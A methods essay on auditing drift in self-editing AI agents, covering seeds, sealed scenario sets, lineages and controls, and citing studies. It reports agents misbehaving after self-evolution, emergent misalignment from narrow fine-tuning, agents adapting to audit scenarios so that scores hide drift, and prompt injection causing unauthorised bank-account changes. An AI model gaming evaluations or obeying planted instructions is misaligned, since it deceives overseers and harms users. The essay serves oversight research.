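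Using the same environment seed for every checkpoint is usually worthwhile. If the simulated accounts server fails in the third episode of scenario 40 for one checkpoint, it should fail there for all of them. Otherwise, some of the apparent change in the agent will come from differences in when the server failed. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. It works best if the environment draws its events in advance. If it instead draws a random number at each tool call, an extra call by one checkpoint changes which numbers its later calls receive.

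Fixing the auditor's seed can make it open the conversation identically each time, but its later messages depend on the agent's replies. The judge therefore scores two different transcripts, so reusing its seed doesn't hold its random variation constant, while variation from independent draws at least averages out. Keeping the judge's model, settings and rubric fixed matters much more.

Within one checkpoint, each of a scenario's five repeats needs its own seed, and it makes sense to use the same five seeds at every checkpoint. If the team set the sampling seed to 1 for every repeat, it could get the same episode five times. The standard error of one checkpoint's score would then be 4.0 points instead of 2.8, and the team would wrongly conclude from the repeats that the agent has no randomness.

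### What an equal sampling seed does

Two checkpoints can be compared without using the same seed, although some teams believe otherwise. Each checkpoint has an expected rate of misbehaviour, averaged over all the random draws it might make, and separate draws give an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two rates. Using the same seed can at most make that estimate more precise, and it probably adds little precision for long episodes.

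A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the sampler uses to pick tokens. While two checkpoints are writing the same text, the same numbers tend to produce the same choices. After the first different token, the numbers apply to different sentences and soon to different actions. Even an unchanged agent's episodes usually diverge within the first 1% of the record. Suppose two checkpoints with equal seeds have a 1% chance of choosing differently at each token. Their text would still be identical after 100 tokens in 37% of episodes, and after 500 tokens in fewer than 1%.

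How the sampler uses the random numbers also matters. One method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. If an early token becomes slightly more likely, every later boundary moves, and the same number can select an unrelated token. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Gumbel-Max sampler, which gives every token its own random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Two models share all these numbers at each step. If the first model picks "A" when its odds favor "A" over "B" by 60 to 40, the second can't pick "B" when its odds favor "A" by 70 to 30.

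Coupled generation is sampling with an equal seed, using a sampler that makes good use of the shared seed. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is one example. Coupling changes only which answers are paired, not each model's distribution of answers, so the expected difference stays the same. The gain in precision comes from the covariance, as with reused scenarios.

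The ideal case is a behaviour that depends on a single yes-or-no token. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability 20% at one checkpoint and 25% at a later one. With independent draws, 35% of pairs switch (20% for the worse and 15% for the better), and most of these switches cancel. With coupled draws, only 5% switch, all for the worse. The expected net change is 5 points in both cases, but coupling reduces the variance of the difference from about 0.35 to 0.05.

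Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how much coupling helps with real models. They had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, ten times per question with different seeds. When they compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one on computer science questions, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to reach an error of about 3.4 points by 40%. The saving reached 75% for the most similar models. On school mathematics and short programming problems, coupling again helped with similar pairs, such as a model and its compressed 8-bit version, but not with dissimilar ones.

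They expect fine-tuned versions of one model to benefit, which is encouraging for checkpoint audits. Successive checkpoints also normally share a vocabulary, as the method requires. But the tests used only single letters, single numbers, short programs and brief chat replies. None involved an agent making dozens of tool calls, where episodes have far longer to diverge. An outside auditor would also need the model's next-token probabilities, or the provider would have to run the comparison.

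Even if reusing seeds helped modestly, the benefit would be small compared with that of reusing scenarios. In the hypothetical audit, if sharing a seed gave episodes a correlation of 0.1 beyond that due to their shared scenario, the standard error would fall from 2.0 points to 1.9. A team can check for this correlation in a pilot by comparing pairs of episodes that share a seed with pairs that don't.

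Coupling can change how models rank when a judge compares transcripts side by side and the team reports how often each model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts in which coupled and independent generation put different models first by average win rate, however many samples the team collects. In their experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with its 8-bit version under independent generation but ranked first alone under coupled generation. For yes-or-no outcomes, counting wins minus losses removes the discrepancy.

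### Paired runs on machines that remain random

Shared seeds are useful even if the model never repeats itself exactly. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) compares maintenance policies, which decide when an agent should use actions to recheck stored facts that may be out of date. The agent, a Qwen3-8B model with fixed weights, works for 2,000 steps in a simulated world where paths close and prices change without notice. The paper's seed protocol would also suit comparisons between checkpoints.

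Each seed fixes one version of the world. Both policies in a comparison run in that world on the same machine, one after the other, and different seeds go to different machines. Each run starts by recording a fingerprint of its test code, task list, schedule of world changes and seed, and only runs with matching fingerprints may be compared. The model's sampling on those machines remains nondeterministic, so a rerun reproduces the world but not the score. The analysis therefore treats each seed as one observation, taking the difference between the two policies within each seed and calculating an interval from those differences.

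At the main budget, the new policy succeeded 71.9% of the time and the simpler alternative 61.9%. Across five seeds, the standard deviations were 2.3 and 2.0 points. If the two sets of runs had been independent, the difference would have had a standard error of about 1.4 points. Wu and colleagues report an interval of 8.6 to 11.4 points for the difference, which implies a standard error of only about 0.5. Some worlds were evidently harder than others for both policies, and pairing removed most of that variation without controlling the agent's tokens.

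In the invented audit, one fingerprint would cover the scenarios, simulated office, auditor, judge and environment seed, which should all stay the same across checkpoints. The agent's saved state would have a separate identifier because it should differ.

### When the agent learns the scenarios

A drawback of reusing scenarios is that a changing agent may adapt to them. Even if every episode runs on a fresh copy of the agent, transcripts can reach the original through shared logs or enter its next round of training. Developers can also fit the agent to the scenarios without copying any of their text, by keeping whichever instructions score best on them.

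Absorption can hide drift. Suppose the ten rewrites raise the invented agent's misbehaviour from 20% to 25% in its general work, but the agent has learned 30 of the 100 scenarios and now misbehaves in only 5% of episodes on those 30. The audit score is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 5% = 19%, one percentage point lower than before, even though the agent misbehaves more often in its general work.

One protection is a sealed set of scenarios. The team writes these with the others, assigns them to the set at random, and keeps them away from the agent, its training data and the people who tune it. Each family of scenarios should go in or stay out as a whole, since an agent that learns one variant of a template has probably learned the rest. The team can still make a paired comparison because it has saved the first checkpoint. After the last rewrite, it can open the set and run it on copies of both the first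 and last checkpoints. If the sealed set has 100 scenarios, the estimated change has the same standard error of 2.2 points as before, and the agent had no chance to learn the scenarios in between.

The team can then compare the change on the sealed scenarios with the change on the open ones. In the example, the sealed set would on average show a rise of 5 points and the open set a fall of 1. The standard error of that 6-point gap is about 3.2 points, so the team would have about an even chance of detecting it. If the changes differ, the sealed set is the better guide to drift, even if the gap isn't statistically significant. The set no longer counts as sealed once somebody uses its results to adjust the agent.

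Because a sealed set gives results only late, a team that wants protection at every checkpoint can use a rotating panel, which keeps most scenarios from one checkpoint to the next and replaces the rest, as labour-force surveys do with households. If the team keeps 80 of the 100 scenarios, the difference between the two overall averages has a standard error of 2.7 points. Comparing only the 80 shared scenarios reduces this to 2.5, and a panel that never changes gives 2.2. If the team replaces 20 scenarios each time, no original scenario remains after five rotations, and the standard error of a simple comparison with the first checkpoint is back to 4.0 points.

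Saved checkpoints can solve this problem too. Whenever 20 new scenarios enter the panel, the team also runs them on a copy of the first checkpoint, so that every scenario in use has its own baseline. This adds 100 episodes per rotation, or 1,000 over the ten rewrites, to the 5,500 in the original plan. The team should draw the new scenarios at random from a pool written at the start. Otherwise, a difference in results between old and new scenarios could reflect a change in how the team writes them rather than what the agent has learned.

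## Why independent lineages, not episodes, are the sample

Reusing scenarios and seeds makes the comparison between two checkpoints more precise, but both checkpoints still come from a single history of the agent. If the team in the invented audit concludes from one such history that rewriting instructions tends to make agents worse, more episodes can't support the conclusion, for these reasons:

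1. The conclusion is about a process, here ten rewrites from a given starting state.
2. If the team ran the process again from that state, it would get a different last checkpoint with a different true rate of misbehaviour.
3. All episodes from one last checkpoint share that checkpoint's rate, including whatever was peculiar to the repetition that produced it.
4. Extra episodes therefore measure that one rate more precisely, but they can't show how far the rates of other repetitions would lie from it.

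The claim that repetitions differ is the only part of the argument that experiments can test. If the process always produced the same result, one lineage would be enough. The rest of the argument matters more the more the results differ, and measurements of that difference vary a great deal.

Pseudoreplication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984, is the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were independent units. Someone who fertilises one field, leaves another alone and measures 500 plants in each has a thousand plants but only two fields, so a difference in drainage could be mistaken for an effect of the fertiliser. In an audit of a process, each lineage is an experimental unit, like a field, and its episodes are repeated measurements, like the plants.

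Treating successive checkpoints as independent samples is the same mistake. Eleven checkpoints from one lineage, with 500 episodes each, are still a sample of one lineage. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) correctly uses the training run as its unit of replication and counts a run's checkpoints, and any new runs started from them, as repeated measurements of that run.

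### What 1,500 episodes from three lineages are worth

Survey statisticians faced this problem when they interviewed several people in the same village. Their correction, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Leslie Kish, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here n is the number of episodes per lineage, and the intraclass correlation refers to lineages instead of questions. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. (Qiu's multiplier for families of scenarios is the square root of the same expression.)

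Suppose the invented team runs the whole process three times, with 500 episodes at the last checkpoint of each lineage. The lineages' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (a variance of 0.0016), and the episode variance is 0.10. The variance between scenarios drops out because every lineage is tested on the same 100 scenarios.

- The intraclass correlation is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.10), or 0.0157.
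- The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.0157, or about 8.9.
- The 1,500 episodes are worth 1,500/8.9, or about 170 independent ones.

An intraclass correlation under 2% has a large effect here because the formula multiplies it by 499. Adding more episodes from the same three lineages barely helps. With 5,000 per lineage, the 15,000 episodes would be equivalent to 188 independent ones, and no number of episodes from three lineages could be equivalent to more than 3/0.0157, or about 190.

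Now suppose the team makes six lineages with the same process and splits them at random into two groups of three, so there is no real difference between the groups. Each lineage's score has a variance of 0.0016 + 0.10/500 = 0.0018, so the average of three has a variance of 0.0006, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 0.0012 and a standard error of 3.5 points. A test that ignores lineages treats the data as two groups of 1,500 independent episodes and gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.1016/1500), or 1.2 points. It reports a difference whenever the groups are more than 1.96 × 1.2, or 2.3 points, apart. That threshold is 0.66 of the true standard error, and a normal variable falls at least that far from its mean 51% of the time, so the test's false-alarm rate is 51% instead of the nominal 5%. With 5,000 episodes per lineage, the rate would be 83%, because the extra data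 shrink the calculated standard error but barely reduce the true one.

The remedy is to average the episodes of each lineage and treat the averages as the data, which leaves three numbers per group. Spread is hard to estimate from three numbers, so the cut-off for the test rises from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors, and the groups would typically have to be almost 10 points apart for the test to detect a difference. This low sensitivity reflects how little evidence three lineages per group provide. Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem, because they need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 and gives false-alarm rates of 8% to 12% for comparisons based on 11 to 20.

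### Separating seeds, maps and evaluation noise

The figure of 4 points is invented, and a real team has to measure it. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows how to do this on a problem small enough to run on a laptop. The agents are tiny neural networks in a grid world of 7 by 7 cells. They see only the cells in front of them and have 32 steps to pick up a red ball. One type, an LSTM, carries a memory from step to step, and the other, an MLP, has none. In a pilot with three training seeds, the LSTM had led by 17 to 42 points.

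The main study trained both types on the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in all. A training seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random choices of action during training. Each finished network played 64 test maps once, then three more times with its weights unchanged and new random draws. The results have the same structure as a repeated audit, with seeds as lineages, maps as scenarios and plays as episodes, and they allow four kinds of variation to be separated:

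- between seeds, because some runs produce better agents
- between maps, because some maps are harder for every agent
- between combinations of seed and map, because an agent can be good at maps that others find hard
- between plays of one map by one agent, which is evaluation noise

For s seeds, m maps and r plays, the variance of the average score is

seed/s + (seed × map)/(s × m) + noise/(s × m × r) + map/m

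where each word stands for its variance. The final term applies only to claims about new maps. If both types of agent play the same maps, it cancels from the comparison.

For the MLP, the estimated variance was 0.0032 between seeds, 0.0184 for seed-map combinations, 0.1313 for noise and 0.0911 between maps. Per episode, the noise variance is about 40 times the seed variance. But a run's score is an average over 64 maps, which reduces the noise variance to 0.0021 and leaves the seed variance unchanged. Noise then makes up 37% of the variance between runs' scores. Its share was 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the gap between the MLP and the LSTM, so most of the difference between runs was a real difference between trained agents.

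The LSTM finished at 84.0% and the MLP at 58.9%, with standard deviations across seeds of 8.7 and 8.2 points. Reveron-Fonseca used the variances to calculate how many paired seeds a study would need to detect a given gap with 80% power. The second figure in each cell is for three plays of every map instead of one.

| Metric | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success at the end of training | 43 / 36 seeds | 11 / 9 | 3 / 3 |
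| Average success over the whole of training | 9 / 8 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Share of runs that "acquired" the task | 369 / 183 | 93 / 46 | 24 / 12 |

Tripling the plays lowers the requirement in the first cell only from 43 seeds to 36, and by the same formula it would stay above 30 even with unlimited plays. The smallest entries are too low, as in the planning table for coding agents.

The bottom row matters for audits because it is a yes-or-no verdict on a whole run. A run "acquired" the task if two successive checkpoints passed a threshold. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and an estimated 76% of the verdict's variance came from evaluation noise. An audit that counts how many lineages crossed a drift threshold would have the same weakness. Each lineage's average score is much more informative.

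Claims about new maps are also limited by the number of maps tested. With 64 maps, the choice of maps alone leaves an error of about 7 points either way in the MLP's score, so no number of seeds could narrow its interval to 5 points either way. Scenarios set a similar floor on the standard error of a single checkpoint, and adding lineages can't make up for having too few scenarios, or vice versa.

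Repeating the runs across seeds also did not explain the LSTM's advantage. The LSTM was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, so the advantage was clearly real, but it took controls to find the cause. In a second set of runs, tested on maps kept sealed until the analysis plan was fixed, the LSTM scored 95.0%. A memoryless network of the same size scored 65.1%, but 91.7% when it also received the current step number. Episodes ended at a fixed limit and earlier success earned a higher reward, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time.

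### Four training seeds in a contamination audit

Language models are closer to AI agents. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 mathematics questions from a test and held out another 100 for comparison. They then measured how much more accuracy rose on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones, both in the original wording and in paraphrases the models had never seen.

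At first, each model had one training run. Opoku and Banahene later repeated the experiment under three more training seeds, with the seeds and the reporting rules fixed in advance.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Range over four runs | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Range over four runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 points | 8 points | 15 points | 16 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
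| OLMo-2-1B | 46 | 8 | 36 | 12 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18 | 9 | 21 | 15 |

Four draws from a normal distribution span about two standard deviations on average, so ranges of 8 or 9 points suggest a standard deviation of about 4. For paraphrases, Qwen's range was as large as the effect. A single run would have given the right sign in all four models, but its estimate of the effect's size could have been badly wrong.

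The extra seeds hardly changed the main result, the share of the gain that carried over to paraphrases. It moved from 77% to 76%, and its interval of 50% to 113% didn't narrow. Repeating the training checked that the first result wasn't a fluke of one run, but every run used the same 200 questions, and only more questions could have made the share more precise.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the spread between runs can differ between models. The experiment used ten seeds per condition for each of two smaller models, with the trained run as the unit of analysis. Adding the test questions to the training data raised the advantage on the original wording by 2.0 points in SmolLM2-360M and by 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but only the smaller effect was statistically significant. In runs without contamination, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.6 points for SmolLM2 and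 6.1 for Qwen.

### Misalignment rates and the missing repetitions

Researchers who study emergent misalignment ask almost the same question as drift auditors. They study how fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. But repeated fine-tuning is expensive, and the published rates often don't show how much runs differ.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice misbehaved in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 1,344 answers each. If the answers are treated as independent, the 7.7-point gap between the financial and medical models is more than four standard errors. That is good evidence that these two models differ, but with only one lineage for each kind of advice, the gap could also reflect variation between fine-tuning runs. If repeated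 fine-tunings had a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the invented audit, the standard error would be 5.9 points and the gap only 1.3 standard errors.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is far broader, with eight models and thirteen datasets. Running several seeds for all 104 combinations would have cost too much, and the paper acknowledges that its error estimates leave out much of the variation between fine-tuning runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. This makes the average more reliable, but a reader planning an audit also needs the three separate rates, because their spread determines the sample size.

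Where researchers have measured the spread, it ranges from serious to trivial. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with only the seed changed and found variation roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for sampling of test questions. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to arrange teams of agents, post-trained each variant three times from the same checkpoint and found much smaller variation. The largest standard deviation on any benchmark was 1.94 points, and most were below 0.6. With a lineage standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 1,500 episodes of the invented audit would provide as much information as about 1,270 independent ones, and ignoring lineages would do little harm. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, since the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, but low figures on most benchmarks are unlikely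 to be due to chance.

Limited evidence also suggests that fine-tuning for misalignment may be fairly repeatable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. The largest such advantage in alignment was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers, so part of it was evaluation noise. However, they varied the schedule, not the seed, and their measure ignores cases where the better-aligned run fitted the training data less well, so it can't be used to estimate the spread between lineages.

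All of this evidence concerns training. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may vary more, because an odd rule written in the first round can shape the material for every later round, but this is a guess. A team should measure the spread in its own process.

#### Repetitions that aren't independent

Lineages can also share more than the team intended. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images, used a different seed for each of three training runs. But the software never passed the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the same examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats its standard deviations as a lower bound.

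The invented team would make a similar mistake if it gave all its lineages the same ten batches of work in the same order. The lineages would then differ only because of the random draws behind each rewrite, and the result would apply only to agents that receive those batches. That may be what the team wants to know, but it isn't enough for a company whose customers will all give their agents different work.

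Rerunning a lineage with the same seed adds no new observations if the process is deterministic. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated six pilot runs with their original seeds, the final weights matched bit for bit. The repeats were useful only as a check on the software.

### When one lineage is enough

Other lineages are irrelevant to deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint. They matter when the team also uses the audit to support the procedure that produced the checkpoint, or to justify not fully auditing the next version. If the agent keeps rewriting its instructions after release, each customer's copy starts a new lineage from the audited checkpoint.

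The objection also needs care if the team made several lineages and released the best. In the invented audit, the best of three lineages would score on average 3.6 points below the process's mean rate, or about 21% if that mean is 25%. Most of that advantage is real for the released checkpoint, but customers who run the process themselves should expect 25%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found that, in a random sample of model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with fine-tuned models), only 1.5% gave results for more than one training run and none reported how often runs fail. Two cards stated that the released model was the best of three seeds.

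A selected checkpoint's lead may not carry over to other tests either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used two test sets to compare image classifiers trained with different seeds. The correlation between robustness scores on the two sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for pictures of frost on Mars. A team that picks a lineage by its audit score should therefore audit it again on scenarios not used to choose it.

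### Substitutes when the process is too expensive to repeat

A developer can't repeat the training of a frontier model ten times, but it often doesn't need to, because a lineage starts where the intervention starts. If the question is what a fine-tuning step does to an existing model, only that step needs repeating, as in *PRISM*. Similarly, if an agent rewrites its instructions while its weights stay fixed, only the rewriting process needs repeating. Repetition is impractical only when the intervention is the expensive training run itself. The developer can then limit its conclusion to the checkpoints it has, or use indirect evidence about how much other runs would differ.

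A standard deviation borrowed from related runs can serve as indirect evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this approach. Some of its training conditions have several seeds and others only one, so it pools the variance between seeds from the conditions with several and adds the result to the uncertainty of the single-seed conditions. If the invented team had one lineage with a rise of 6 points and borrowed a standard deviation of 4, its 95% interval for the average effect of the process would run from about −3 to +15 points. That interval includes zero, so the one lineage would not establish that the process causes a rise on average. The borrowed figure can also be far off, since the standard deviations of the two small models in *CleanScore* differed by a factor of almost four.

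#### Branching from a checkpoint in mid-process

A team can save money by running the first part of the process once and repeating only the rest. Suppose the invented team runs five rewrites, makes three copies of the agent and has each copy make the remaining five. This takes 20 rewrites instead of 30. If every rewrite adds equal variance, half of the final variance of 16 square points arises before the split and half after.

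The standard deviation among the three branches would be √8, or 2.8 points, so the team would calculate a standard error of √(8/3), or 1.6 points, for the average of the process. The true standard error is √(8 + 8/3), or 3.3 points, because all three branches share the first five rewrites. Three full lineages would reduce it to 2.3 points, but adding more branches can't bring it below 2.8. If the early rewrites matter most, the branches will agree closely and the team will underestimate the error even more.

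Branches are a valid way to study the narrower question of what is likely to happen to this agent from here on. By splitting a run at different points, a team can also learn when lineages begin to diverge. When a study mixes branches with full runs, its analysis should group the branches by source run, as *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* does in its fits of training cost.

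#### Smaller models

Developers routinely test training choices on small models before committing to a large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested how well this works for choosing training data. They used models trained on 25 collections of text and checked whether small models ranked pairs of collections in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Guessing would give the same order for 50% of pairs. Models with 60 million parameters gave the same order for 92% of pairs on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, but for only 64% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

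So small models can show the direction of an effect on some measures but are little better than chance on others. Misbehaviour may be one of the harder things to predict from small models, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to emergent misalignment. Even when small models rank averages correctly, their spread between runs may differ from that of large models. It makes sense to use small models to run many lineages and find out whether the process can produce very different outcomes at all. If it can, a single large run deserves less trust, but we can't tell from the small models how much less.

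#### Variation between adjacent checkpoints

The substitute that takes the least compute is to use the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of one run as an estimate of the spread between runs. This needs no new training. Heineman and colleagues tested it by training twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and comparing the two spreads on each benchmark. Across benchmarks, the R² (the share of variation in one spread that the other accounts for) was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

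These correlations mean that benchmarks whose scores jump around near the end of a run also tend to have scores that vary more between runs. This helps people choose between benchmarks, as Heineman and colleagues intended, but an audit needs the size of the spread between lineages, which a correlation doesn't provide. The spread within a run and the spread between runs could differ by a factor of three on every benchmark and still correlate perfectly. Also, all twenty models were in pretraining, the first stage, where a model learns from general text, and the tests measured knowledge and skill, not conduct.

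Adjacent checkpoints of an agent that edits itself share a history of rewrites. If an early rewrite adds a rule that makes the agent skip checks, the rule is probably still there in every later checkpoint. The last five scores may then lie within a point or two of each other but far from where another lineage would have ended. Each new rewrite also changes the agent, so the scatter between neighbouring checkpoints mixes episode noise with drift. A team can use that scatter to notice an unstable process, but it can't conclude from a steady series that a second lineage would have ended in the same place.

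## Attributing a change to the intervention

If several independent lineages all get worse, agents that go through the process probably tend to get worse. To show that the intervention is the cause, the team also has to know how the lineages would have scored without it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna et al., 2022), a survey of methods from economics, expresses this with potential outcomes. Each lineage has two possible final scores, one with the intervention and one without, and the effect of the intervention is the difference between them. The team can observe only one of these scores for each lineage, so it has to estimate the other from a control.

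Copying an agent's starting state and running the copy without the intervention comes close to observing the same agent both with and without it. But the copy makes different random draws and soon diverges from the original, so it shows only one of the many histories the agent could have had without the intervention. The comparison therefore gives an average effect over lineages, but not the effect in any particular lineage.

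Control lineages should start from the same checkpoint as the treated lineages and have the same batches, timing and audits. The intervention should be assigned at random, even when all the copies start out identical, because what happens to them afterwards can differ. If the team ran every rewriting lineage in March and every control in April, a change in the provider's servers would look like an effect of rewriting. The lineages also mustn't influence each other. If a control reads from a skill library that the rewriting lineages contribute to, it has received part of the intervention.

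Assignment is furthest from random when the agent itself decides when to change. Chen and colleagues warn about comparing episodes in which an agent wrote something to lasting memory with episodes in which it didn't. The agent may write more often after long or unusual tasks, which may be riskier anyway, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of memory. To measure that effect, a team has to switch memory off in randomly chosen lineages.

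### What each control rules out

| Control | What it receives | Explanation it tests | Conclusion if a difference remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen agent | Nothing; the team audits the first checkpoint again alongside the last | The judge, tools or test environment changed | The agent's behaviour changed |
| Iteration without the suspect ingredient | The same batches, notes and time, but no self-editing | The work or the accumulated memory changed the agent | Self-editing caused the change, through content, length or both |
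| Neutral substitute | Edits of similar length in the same position, with no new content | Any edit of that length would have had this effect | The content of the rewrites caused the change |
| Removal of one item | The final agent without one of its rules | The rest of the final instructions are enough to produce the behaviour | That rule contributes to the behaviour of this agent |

Suppose the frozen agent in the invented audit scores 20% at the start and 21% when the team audits it again at the end. Lineages that do the work without self-editing finish at 22% on average, lineages with neutral edits at 23%, and lineages that rewrite their instructions at 27%. Ignoring noise, 1 point of the 7-point rise comes from the audit, 1 from the work, 1 from editing itself, and 4 from what the agent wrote. A team with only the frozen agent as a control would have attributed 6 points to rewriting.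 The frozen agent is still worth including because it needs only another 500 episodes and no new lineages.

A substitute for the intervention can be neutral in one respect and not in another. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with fixed weights that store lessons from harmless tasks and retrieve a few of them for each new task. Across five models, the agents carried out an average of 41.2% of harmful web-browser tasks before they had any lessons and 53.4% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra detail in the system instructions, keeping the total length the same, the average was 42.6%. For household robots in simulation, the averages were 23.3% before lessons, 29.9% with lessons and 22.7% with the extra detail. The rate was higher with lessons than with the extra detail in all ten combinations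 of model and test.

A longer prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the rise. However, the padding went into the system instructions, whereas the lessons went between the instructions and the task. The control can't separate the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of putting any worked example in that position. In a further test, retrieving more lessons made GPT-4o less safe, but it also put more text in that position. An irrelevant lesson of equal length in the same position would be a better control.

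### Difference-in-differences

When the groups start from different scores, the usual estimate is

effect = (treated last − treated first) − (control last − control first)

If the rewriting lineages go from 20% to 26% and the controls from 20% to 22%, the estimated effect is 6 − 2, or 4 percentage points. The estimate relies on parallel change, the assumption that without the intervention the rewriting lineages would on average have changed as much as the controls did. It also relies on the intervention having no effect before it begins, which would be false if the first checkpoint already contained a message telling the agent that it will soon rewrite its instructions.

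If the lineages share a starting checkpoint and are assigned to groups at random, parallel change holds on average by design. The first score is then the same for both groups and cancels, so the team can compare only the last scores. Auditing the starting checkpoint separately for every lineage and subtracting the results only adds noise. In the invented audit, with three lineages per group, this would raise the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.7.

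Difference-in-differences is more useful when a team can't assign the intervention. For example, some of a company's customers may have switched on self-editing while others didn't. Suppose agents misbehave in 20% of episodes in the first group and 10% in the second. The company then updates the model behind all of them, which multiplies both rates by 1.3, to 26% and 13%. Self-editing had no effect, but the difference-in-differences estimate is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points.

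On a logarithmic scale the two groups would have changed equally and the estimate would be zero. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that, unless assignment is random or nearly random, parallel change holds on every such scale only under conditions that are often quite restrictive. Theory often gives no clear reason to prefer one scale, so the team in this example couldn't tell from the four percentages whether self-editing does harm.

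Analysts often check whether the two groups were changing in parallel before the intervention. Roth and colleagues point out that these checks often have little power. With one agent in each group and the same scenarios at two earlier checkpoints, the difference between the two groups' changes would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The team would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a real divergence of 3 points. Going ahead only when the check finds no divergence can also bias the result.

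Asking how much divergence would overturn the conclusion is more informative. If the estimated effect is 4 points and the groups had diverged by at most 3 points over earlier periods of the same length, the team can assume that the later divergence was no larger. The effect is then between 1 and 7 points, before allowing for sampling error. To estimate that error, Roth and colleagues recommend grouping the data at the level at which treatment is independently assigned, which in an audit means by lineage or customer, not by episode.

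### An audit of financial agents

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) combined most of these safeguards. Its agent, Qwen 3.7 Flash, handles tasks in a simulated online bank. The study compared three published methods for learning from experience without changing an agent's weights. SkillOpt edits a document of skills and accepts an edit only after a validation test. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful tasks into reusable workflows. ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task.

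Each of the three lineages followed the same steps:

1. The unevolved agent carried out 22 harmless tasks, two from each of 11 families.
2. All three methods received this record, identical to the last byte, and each built its own skills, workflows or memories from it.
3. Li and Zhu froze the results.
4. Only then did the software release the test versions of the tasks, on which they ran the evolved agents and the unevolved one.

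With identical records, no method can look better just because its agent happened to have more useful experiences. The methods still differ in several ways at once, so the study compares whole methods and can't show, for instance, that storing workflows is worse than storing lessons.

Li and Zhu also tested the automatic checkers before running any model. Of 16 checkers, four accepted results they should have rejected, including one that passed every answer. Li and Zhu repaired three and dropped the fourth, which left 15 task families.

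Each condition had 135 harmless test cases and 405 attacked cases, which had instructions planted in data that the agent might read. The analysis of SkillOpt leaves out five attacked cases that the provider blocked. Counting them as failed attacks would lower its attack success rate only from 53.0% to 52.3%. "Exposure" in the table is the share of attacked cases in which the planted text reached the model, and an unauthorised change is any change to the account beyond what the task allowed.

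| Method and measure | Unevolved | Evolved | Change in each lineage (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillOpt, tasks completed correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% | +11.1, +15.6, +2.2 |
| SkillOpt, exposure | 82.0% | 94.3% | +4.4, +19.3, +13.3 |
| SkillOpt, attack success | 49.6% | 53.0% | −7.4, +7.3, +10.4 |
| SkillOpt, unauthorised changes | 58.3% | 68.5% | +0.7, +12.2, +17.8 |
| ReasoningBank, tasks completed correctly | 74.1% | 85.9% | +8.9, +11.1, +15.6 |
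| ReasoningBank, attack success | 49.6% | 47.4% | −3.0, −1.5, −2.2 |

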